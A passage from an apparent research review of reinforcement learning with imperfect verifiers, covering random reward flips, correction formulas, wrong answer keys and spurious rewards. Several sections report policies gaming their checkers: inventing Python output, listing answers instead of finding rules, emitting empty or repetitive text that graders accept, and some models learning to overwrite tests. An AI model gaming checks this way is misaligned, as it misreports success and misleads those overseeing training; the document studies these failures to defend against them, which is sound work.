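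Without added flips, S-GRPO beat Shen and colleagues' own GRPO runs by an average of 1.5 to 4.5 points across four benchmarks, depending on the model. This suggests the weighting helps somewhat with ordinary rewards. But each score averages the three best checkpoints of a run, so the scores are little help in judging how steady training was or how much repeated runs would differ.

### Flipping whole groups or single responses

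Errors that occur at the same rate can be distributed differently within a group. In experiments on MBPP, where the reward is the share of three unit tests that a program passes, Plesner and colleagues kept the error rate at 10% and changed only which results flipped together. The table gives the average reward on 90 validation problems at the end of training, scored with accurate tests.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
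|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the group did less harm than errors in single responses. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern appears in both models.

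A possible reason is that the two kinds of flip affect advantages differently. Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. Doing this with probability f multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2f, which is again J. A group whose programs are all correct stays uniform after the flip and still has zero gradient. Independent flips break up such groups and penalize correct programs, just as accidental test failures do. Uniform groups become more common as the policy improves, so independent flips probably become more damaging.

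With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's reward, averaged over two late evaluations, stayed within 1 point of the clean value of 0.890 at error rates up to 20% and was 2.0 points below it at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a safe threshold. At 40%, the reward dropped substantially, and single-attempt accuracy was 0.756, compared with 0.814 for clean training. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts still matched the clean value.

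Part of this tolerance may come from a penalty that Plesner and colleagues never flipped, which always took 0.25 points from a response without a proper code block. The untrained model scored 0.487, partly because many responses ran out of tokens before finishing, so it could gain a good deal by learning to deliver code at all. Their records do not separate that gain from improvements in programming.

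*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also flipped rewards by question, so that all answers to a question shared the same error, and trained with PPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions. Without flips, it reached 75.85%. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

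Llama 3.1 8B may be harder to train steadily. In Plesner and colleagues' runs on MBPP, it peaked at 0.658 with accurate tests and then fell to 0.505. With 10% whole-group flips, it fell from 0.651 to 0.542. Because the model lost much of its gain even with clean rewards, these runs are weak evidence about the effect of noise.

### Slower learning or a worse result

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach a less reassuring conclusion than Rad and colleagues. They extend Mroueh's idealized analysis of training with a KL penalty of weight β. If the policy succeeds at rate s and the reference policy at rate s₀, the success rate after the next round is

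1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀)/s₀) × exp(−J/(βσ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy marks at success rate s. They prove that random errors with positive J always lower the level at which this sequence settles, though it stays above s₀.

The weight of the KL penalty, β, determines how much lower noisy training settles. In the first section's example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that is right a quarter of the time, clean training settles near 0.81. With 10% false negatives and 30% false positives, the formula gives 0.53. With β = 0.1, both clean and noisy training settle above 0.999. The two theories are therefore compatible. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and a weaker reward signal moves it less far away. Without a penalty, the difference between clean and noisy training disappears if training lasts long enough.

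El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped the rewards of individual responses during training. They used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.7% to 35.0% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives.

Results from the random-flip experiments, in percent, look like this side by side:

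| Model and test | Errors shared by | J | Clean | Noisy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | nobody (one response at a time) | 0.8 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python problems | nobody | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | the group | 0.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | nobody | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | nobody | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 27.4 |
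| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | the question | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 3.8 |

J does not predict the size of the loss. Gupta and Joshi attribute the large losses to a fixed training budget, a KL penalty and the absence of clipping, and the evidence for each differs.

A limited training budget can by itself make slower learning lower a model's final performance. Rad and colleagues used clipping and no KL penalty, and their noisy runs still finished below the clean one because they learned more slowly and all runs stopped at the same step. Egashira and colleagues' controlled arithmetic experiments also fit this explanation. By Gupta and Joshi's account, random errors in those experiments mostly delayed learning, though one model, OLMo, ended lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers.

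The case for the KL penalty is mostly theoretical, since none of these experiments varied its weight while holding the noise fixed. Clipping has one direct test, a short experiment in which El Mansouri and colleagues restored it. Gupta and Joshi put the resulting gain for the noisy baseline at about 6 points, which is sizable but too small to account for a loss of 27 or 31 points.

Plesner and colleagues' comparison shows that it also matters whether errors are shared within a group. This helps explain why the runs with 30% and 40% flips per group or question lost so little. It cannot explain why Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B differed, because both had the same kind of flips, the same J and the same test. That difference must come from the model or its response to this training setup, and the theory has no term for either. Perhaps Llama-3.2-3B improved little even with clean rewards, so there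 was little improvement for noise to reduce.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, it is possible to adjust the marks so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each mark r with

(r − FP) / J.

With 10% false negatives and 30% false positives, the reward becomes 1.17 for a pass and −0.50 for a rejection. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0, the same averages a perfect verifier would give.

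In plain GRPO this correction has no effect, because it only shifts and scales the marks, and GRPO's normalization undoes both. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free marks would have had. In Dr. GRPO the shift still cancels but the scaling remains, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty and may also act like a higher learning rate, but it does not identify any wrong marks.

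This may be why four corrected runs did better than clean training, three of them with Llama-3.2-1B. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, that model reached 59.8% on GSM8K without the correction and 71.0% with it, compared with 65.7% for the clean run. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler possibility is that larger advantages would have improved the clean run too.

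They also tried the method with real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from a fifth of the training data. With AceMath-7B-RM as grader, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other mathematics gains with Dr. GRPO were 2.3 to 4.5 points, and the programming gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

For plain GRPO, the full correction raised scores by 2.7 and 2.8 points with two reward models. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the rewards but keeps the usual division by the standard deviation, which by their algebra is equivalent to no correction. It scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected GRPO with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. Equivalent procedures can differ only by chance or details of implementation, so the drop does not support their interpretation that the variance adjustment is necessary. Differences of this size also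 make it hard to attribute gains of under 3 points to the correction.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two methods in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One of them, the backward correction, is like the formula above in that it recovers the true mark on average and needs both error rates. It works poorly when J is small. With J = 0.1, the corrected marks for a pass and a rejection are 10 points apart, so each remaining error has a very large effect.

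The forward correction adjusts the update instead of reconstructing the reward, and needs only the false-negative rate, FN. One option is to weight a pass by FN and a rejection by FN − 1. With 10% false negatives, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A right response then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it gets no direct push on average. With 30% false positives, a wrong response averages 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, which is −J. Making wrong responses less likely makes right ones more likely, so the average update points in the same direction as it would with noise-free rewards. The weights also don't grow as J shrinks.

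According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. They apply both corrections after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

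Both methods assume that every correct response has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong one the same chance of being accepted. If the errors are concentrated on particular questions, an average error rate is wrong for nearly all questions.

### Wrong keys drawn from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that Lv and colleagues' random flips are unrealistic, because a rule-based verifier gives the same response the same mark every time. They consider errors in the answer keys the most persistent kind. To test these, they used wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to DeepScaleR problems as the keys. An earlier dataset built this way had contained many right answers, so they removed those first, which left 12,769 problems with keys that were almost certainly wrong.

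They then trained the same model with GRPO on different mixtures of right and wrong keys. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With only wrong keys, the model did about as well as one rewarded for any boxed answer. It still beat the untrained model on a single attempt, but when both had several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer. Its responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after clean training.

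The training reward, however, was 149% higher with wrong keys than with right ones, because the wrong keys were answers that the model already tended to give. Entropy was 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already favors and so makes it less likely to find better answers.

Youden's J, when calculated for each question, helps explain why wrong answer keys differ from random flips. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer, so J is negative. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the policy will get worse at that question, however high J is on average. Repeating the question does not help, because the wrong key produces the same error every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a prompt came up again, so errors in one pass over the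 data could offset those in another.

A correction based on average error rates cannot fix this, because it treats questions with right and wrong answer keys alike. Zhu and Kang trained on a dataset with 50% wrong keys and gave the forward correction the true error rates. It did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, and neither did DAPO, Dr. GRPO or two other variants. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with clean keys.

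The same happened with human errors. BIRD is a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and Zhu and Kang found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 training examples. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, they were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. Each run went through the 600 examples ten times, so the policy was trained on every wrong query repeatedly, and the gap might be smaller in a single pass over a larger dataset.

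## Experiments with false positives that a model can learn to trigger

A policy cannot learn to trigger random verifier errors, but many real errors depend on what the response contains. A verifier may accept any response that contains a certain phrase, or any number close to the correct answer. A policy that happens to produce such a response is rewarded and produces more of them, so the false-positive rate rises during training. Egashira and colleagues added errors of this kind, one at a time, to an otherwise perfect verifier and recorded how each affected training. Some only slowed learning, while one left the policy able to solve almost no problems.

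### Decimal sums with a faulty verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Training ran for 500 steps with GRPO and a DAPO-style loss, and each step used 64 new prompts with four rollouts per prompt. No prompt was repeated, so the training rollouts also served as a test on unseen problems. Both models started with a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with the error-free verifier.

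After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 further problems. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were right.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
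| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did false negatives tied to format. In the first format experiment, the verifier rejected right answers that used the LaTeX code for a displayed formula, which is common in these models' solutions. The policy stopped using the code and then caught up with clean training. Egashira and colleagues describe the general pattern as a delay, but OLMo finished 9 points below clean training when the verifier required the code, and 13.5 points below when it rejected half of the right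 answers at random. Those runs might have caught up if they had continued past 500 steps, but the experiment doesn't show this.

An extreme version rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. At first the verifier rejected nearly all right answers, and learning took longer to start than in the format experiments. Then both policies evaded the filter, Qwen by answering in Chinese and OLMo by adding repetitive English words that confused the detector. After that, both improved at arithmetic, because the verifier still accepted only right answers and they could raise their reward only by getting more sums right. A policy can't evade a verifier that rejects every answer in some subject, so it gets no useful signal there and cannot improve.

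False positives did more damage. With a tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6 for the sum above. By about step 50, it accepted almost every wrong answer the policy gave. The four answers in nearly every group then got equal marks, which left zero gradient, so the true reward stalled. Widening the tolerance tenfold led to a further loss of only 2 to 4 points, presumably because even the narrower tolerance was easy to satisfy.

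When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then work through the sum much as before, and the true reward reached a plateau. When the trigger word was "python", the policy learned to write Python code followed by a made-up output, without any program being run, and the true reward fell almost to zero. In a published example, the policy's code for the sum above comes with an invented result of about −33.05.

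These patterns held across three random seeds and for OLMo3-32B in shorter runs of 250 steps. Two other algorithms, Dr. GRPO and SAPO, gave similar results, except that when the verifier accepted near-miss answers, Dr. GRPO's plateau began to decline slightly after about step 200.

The starting model mattered more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect. But the model collapsed when the verifier accepted near misses, at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did little to train it to improve. This would explain a lack of progress better than a collapse.

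### Conditional advantage

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" led to such different outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the responses yᵢ in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and A*(yᵢ) is the advantage that response yᵢ would get from an error-free verifier. Suppose a trigger appears in two responses. One is the only right answer in a group of four, with an advantage of +1.73, and the other is a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right, with an advantage of −1.00. The conditional advantage is (1.73 − 1.00)/2 = 0.37. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same prompt.

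The measure is useful because a model rarely learns a word in isolation. Rewarding "python" also rewards writing code and inventing its output. Early in training, an ordinary attempt at a sum succeeds about one time in five, whereas a response containing "python" always passes. If a group has one "python" response and three ordinary attempts, all three attempts fail about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The "python" response then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each ordinary attempt gets −0.58. "Certainly" receives the same undeserved reward, but the working that follows it is mostly sound, so adopting it does the policy less harm.

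Egashira and colleagues tested this idea on OLMo with three-word phrases as triggers. They sampled 9,216 responses from the untrained model and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, 29 with positive conditional advantage and 22 with negative. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final true reward |
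|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The first and last phrases were about equally common, so the verifier made errors at broadly similar rates at the start, but one run reached a plateau and the other collapsed into repeating the prompt. The last two phrases both went with slightly worse answers, but only the last took over, because it was more common. The policy stopped using the rarer one, "let me verify", and ended about where clean training would have taken it. A rare phrase with positive conditional advantage can still spread, because the policy picks it up along with good reasoning.

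The 51 runs are better evidence than two hand-picked words, but they don't establish a tested forecasting rule. They cover one model, one task and a narrow range of frequencies, and 18 of them stopped before the planned 300 steps because of a time limit. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but the four examples above don't fit a simple product. The product for "reason step by" is only about twice as large as for "let me verify", but the final rewards were 0.02 and 0.89, respectively. A threshold would describe the examples better. Calculating the conditional advantage also requires correct marks for a sample of responses, which a developer with a faulty verifier would have to get from another source.

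### When fewer errors do more harm

The clearest evidence against judging a verifier by its error rate comes from an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it. This one-sided verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, so it starts with a lower false-positive rate. Yet the resulting policies were worse, especially for OLMo, and the one-sided tolerance could turn a plateau into a collapse.

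This is probably because the two verifiers reward different targets. A policy that cannot calculate exactly is most likely to be rewarded if it aims for the middle of the accepted range. With a two-sided tolerance of 10%, the middle is the right answer, 79.637. If the verifier accepts only answers from there up to 87.6, the middle is about 83.6, so overestimating is rewarded more often. Youden's J does not capture this difference because it counts errors without regard to which answers they push the policy toward.

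The error rate also matters for a given kind of error. In another set of runs, the verifier accepted triggered responses only some of the time. For "Certainly" and for near misses, lower acceptance rates gave better results. With "python", training no longer collapsed completely at an acceptance rate of 80%, and Qwen's reward fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the error and training was almost normal.

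Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends on the error-free verifier, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that once a policy solves more than half of the problems, an ordinary attempt at the arithmetic passes more often than a trigger that works half the time.

Some features are also hard for a policy to control. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell in a certain range, most runs were only delayed, and the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3. The error was easier to exploit when the range was wider or was near 300, about the average response length that clean training produces.

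### Using a correct verifier some of the time

If an error-free verifier is too expensive to run at every step, a developer might use it at only some of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating it with the faulty verifier. When they used the error-free verifier once every ten steps, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed, slightly later than before. Preventing that collapse required the error-free verifier at every second step.

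In most cases where the remedy worked, the policy still kept producing the trigger and the false-positive rate rose to 1, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Every response then passed on steps with the faulty verifier, so the groups had zero gradient and the policy learned only from the remaining steps. When one step in ten used the correct verifier, that left 50 of the 500 steps, which explains why the curve looks delayed.

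Moya and colleagues develop a related correction that uses correctness labels for some of the accepted responses. It adds an update that makes false positives less likely and correct answers more likely. In their language-model experiment, training reward was rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this trend. They prove that the correction must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty reward. This is consistent with the "python" collapse, which occasional correct steps were too few to stop.

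### A rule-based checker that rewards the wrong skill

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, so the results don't show how often a policy finds an error that nobody planted. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied an unplanted error in a rule-based checker for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains, including which ones travel east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so it also accepts a plain list of the eastbound trains.

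Helff and colleagues trained two copies of an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters for about 500 steps, one with this checker and the other with a stricter version. The stricter version renames all the trains before it tests the answer, so a list of the old names fails while a general rule still works. In the run trained with the original checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The original checker's reward then kept climbing while the stricter checker's levelled off, and it ended about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the two rewards stayed together throughout. With one run per checker, the exact timing may be due to chance, but the runs differed only in the checker and the gap was large.

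The policy's ability to find rules stalled without falling, so this was a plateau. Moya and colleagues give the condition under which the true reward would instead decline. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier makes no false negatives, the true reward is p(1 − q), and it falls while the training reward rises whenever

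p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p), with p rising.

For example, if p goes from 0.50 to 0.60 while q goes from 0.10 to 0.30, the true reward drops from 0.45 to 0.42. Their analysis also shows that exploitation can reinforce itself, because false positives contribute more to the next update when there are more of them among the accepted responses. Whether it does depends on a second term, which can be negative. This term measures whether the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor false positives over right answers.

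Helff and colleagues also found listing in released models. GPT-5-nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and GPT-5-mini used it more often when given more reasoning effort. OLMo-3 32B never used it in 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. This suggests that longer training increased listing. But two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR produced no lists, so RLVR doesn't always lead to listing.

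### Errors shared across many prompts

False positives did not become more common in Zhang's runs with sparse programming tests, which are the main counterexample among natural verifiers. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed flat in one and declined in the other. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have left existing mistakes uncorrected without teaching new ones.

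A possible explanation is that each gap in the tests affected only one task. A policy can use "Certainly" on any prompt, but a bug that slips past the tests for one programming problem usually doesn't help with the next. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this factor by training a very small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible two-digit answers. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. They kept its false-positive rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

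Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training lowered this proportion to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the proportion averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs, and accuracy was 84%. Sharing a wrong answer across problems had a clearer effect with sampled GRPO and groups of eight. There, training reduced the proportion of false positives by 10 percentage points at one extreme and raised it by 66 at the other. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that learning on one problem couldn't affect another, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

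The reason is clearest in a simplified case. Suppose that the policy is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every prompt, and that all prompts influence one another equally. Let u be the share of prompts that accept the wrong answer and V the average pass rate. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward is 1 − V above average, and where the verifier rejects it, its reward is V below average. The total push on the answer is therefore proportional to

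u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A wrong answer that passes on 60% of prompts becomes more likely while the pass rate is below 60% and less likely once the pass rate is above it. A wrong answer that passes on every prompt never becomes less likely in this way. In a real model, u has to be a weighted share, with more weight on prompts where the policy often gives the wrong answer and whose updates strongly affect other prompts. Even then, the formula leaves out other effects that Li and colleagues found to be about as large.

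Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier. The first stopped the verifier from accepting one wrong answer that it had accepted on every problem. The second stopped it from accepting wrong answers that it had each accepted on only one problem. The first repair led to accuracy 8 points higher than the second at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another. Counting errors is therefore not enough to decide which ones to fix first.

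Li and colleagues suggest that their result could explain why Zhang found no growth in false positives, but they did not measure whether the errors in Zhang's data were shared across problems. The explanation fits imperfectly, because Li's model learned to avoid errors specific to one problem, whereas Zhang's false positives persisted. Even an error shared across problems may not spread. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted "let me verify" on every prompt, but the policy stopped using the phrase.

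### Policies that learned to satisfy a model grader

Language models used as graders can make errors that a policy can exploit on any prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe several runs in which policies found such errors. In one, 94% of outputs became the same boilerplate with no solution. In another experiment on the MATH dataset, 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed. Most of the accepted wrong outputs were empty, and the policies settled on them within about 170 steps.

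The runs differed only in their seeds, so chance determined whether a policy came across the flaw early enough to learn to exploit it. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe. Egashira and colleagues' results varied less between seeds, probably because their triggers were common enough to come up in every run.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a study that planted eight biases in graders. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and tended to take longer when the bias was less related to the task. This fits the idea that a trigger spreads more easily if the policy already produces it while trying to solve the problem. A run of 100 steps could have missed most of the failures.

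The final stage can be very fast. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a Qwen2.5-7B run whose reward combined a verifier with a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. Accuracy and reward dropped sharply at step 365. Measurements first looked unusual at step 361, when the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that the verifier marked right. Each step made one update, so the collapse took about five updates. Wrong responses had been long and repetitive earlier, but they caused no trouble because they earned no reward. Giving the repetitive "correct" responses a reward of 0 did not help much because the policy learned forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

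Training against a learned reward model can fail more gradually. *Beyond Binary* (2026) compares ways of training a model to write code over several turns. With a reward model, the share of programs that passed real tests never clearly rose, and it collapsed after about 190 steps. Runs rewarded by executing the tests kept improving. The paper's conclusion that rewards from executed tests are inherently immune to this problem holds for the errors a reward model makes on unfamiliar programs, but not for every exploit. Helff and colleagues' logic checker also applied fixed rules, and their policy still found a way to satisfy it without learning the task.

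Fixes can work when developers know what the policy is exploiting. In *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test environment for AI agents, an agent in training learned to write text that a model-based check wrongly accepted. Adding a check on output style stopped this. In the ten-seed experiment, fine-tuning the grader on examples that had fooled it reduced average false positives during training from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But Gupta and Joshi report that other inputs still fooled the retrained graders 9% to 31% of the time. Huang and colleagues' comparison, covered earlier, favors graders that give a verdict without written reasoning.

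Many model graders nevertheless work well in training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Graders checked each response against a list of criteria and gave partial scores instead of marking it right or wrong. Three frontier models served as reference judges to measure each grader's accuracy and score the trained policies. One inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, gave results within 1 point of the best available grader on average.

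A grader's agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict how well a policy trained with it would do. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an agreement score (F1) of about 0.76 (1 is perfect). Training with Gemma raised the policy's score to 0.34, but a policy that started as Qwen3 8B and was graded by Qwen3 8B ended below its starting level. With the least accurate grader in the study, which had an F1 of 0.54, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy ended well below its starting point, but an 8-billion-parameter policy still improved on the difficult medical questions. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues did not test whether the policies were exploiting their graders, and they ran no controlled repeats with different seeds, so the cause of these failures is uncertain.

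### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi generalize this in their October 2026 survey, concluding that the outcome of training depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce a verifier's errors than on how often the verifier errs. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapses, and errors that the policy cannot trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm.

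The best support comes from experiments that hold the number of errors roughly constant. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, equally common phrases led to a plateau in one case and a collapse in another. In Li and colleagues' experiment, equally large repairs led to very different accuracies. With the one-sided tolerance, the verifier with fewer errors even produced the worse policy. None of these results depends on comparing studies with different models and training budgets.

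Still, "more than its rate" is hard to defend as a general ranking. A high error rate is a warning, even though a low one does not make a verifier safe. Making the "python" trigger work half the time instead of always prevented a collapse. Random errors can also do harm, and El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of up to 30.7 points. The survey itself cites a study in which graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it.

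The claim also risks becoming circular. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. With natural verifiers, researchers usually learn this only by training a policy. The claim can predict something only if they measure exploitability beforehand. Conditional advantage and initial frequency are a start, but researchers have tested them together only on decimal sums with planted errors. Zhang's audit before training correctly identified the tasks where false positives would occur but did not predict how much harm they would do.

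The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some also use other families, as Egashira and colleagues did, but it would be easy to miss that a finding holds only for Qwen. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters. Some evidence suggests that the model family matters. In one experiment where the policy could overwrite the tests, six models were first trained on examples of which 1.2% contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted. There is even less evidence for defenses, since only seven studies tested one against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

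Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make future results easier to compare. Its central requirement is to measure false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training, which would show whether either rate climbs toward 1. They also recommend plotting an independent measure of correctness beside the training reward, testing model graders with deliberately misleading responses, and reporting both the final and the best checkpoint. Reporting results from several seeds would show whether a collapse happens in every run or only some.

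Under the protocol, researchers should evaluate more than one model family and use benchmarks published after the models' training data was collected. They should also do comparison runs that reward answers at random or only for their format. Without these runs, a researcher who sees accuracy rise under a faulty verifier cannot tell whether the model learned from the correct marks or would have improved with almost any reward.

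## Random rewards that raised Qwen2.5-Math scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's score can rise even when the reward carries no information about correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 when a coin toss replaced the verifier, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Studies of faulty rewards usually judge the harm by how far a model's score falls short of clean training, but this works only if the score rises because the reward carries information about correctness.

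### The rewards and the results

Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with GRPO on DeepScaleR for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The runs differed only in the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
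| Incorrect labels | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Incorrect labels can still carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them were close to the right answer, and that a response could match one only if it contained a readable answer. Random rewards carry no information about the response, but the model still gained 15 to 20 points when the probability of a 1 was set to 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%. Only the speed of the gain differed. The reward curve could not show this improvement because the average training reward stays near the chosen probability whatever the policy does.

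The gains depended on the test. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The gains also depended on the model. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Spurious rewards (those unrelated to correctness) almost never helped Llama models and sometimes made them worse. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly even with incorrect labels, but not reliably with random rewards.

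### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

GRPO compares each response with its group, so random rewards don't favor right answers on average, even when most of the rewarded answers are right. If 12 of 16 responses are right, a coin toss rewards six right and two wrong ones on average, and penalizes the same numbers. The rewards and penalties cancel, so the average update is zero. In the terms used earlier, Youden's J is 0, and theory predicts no learning.

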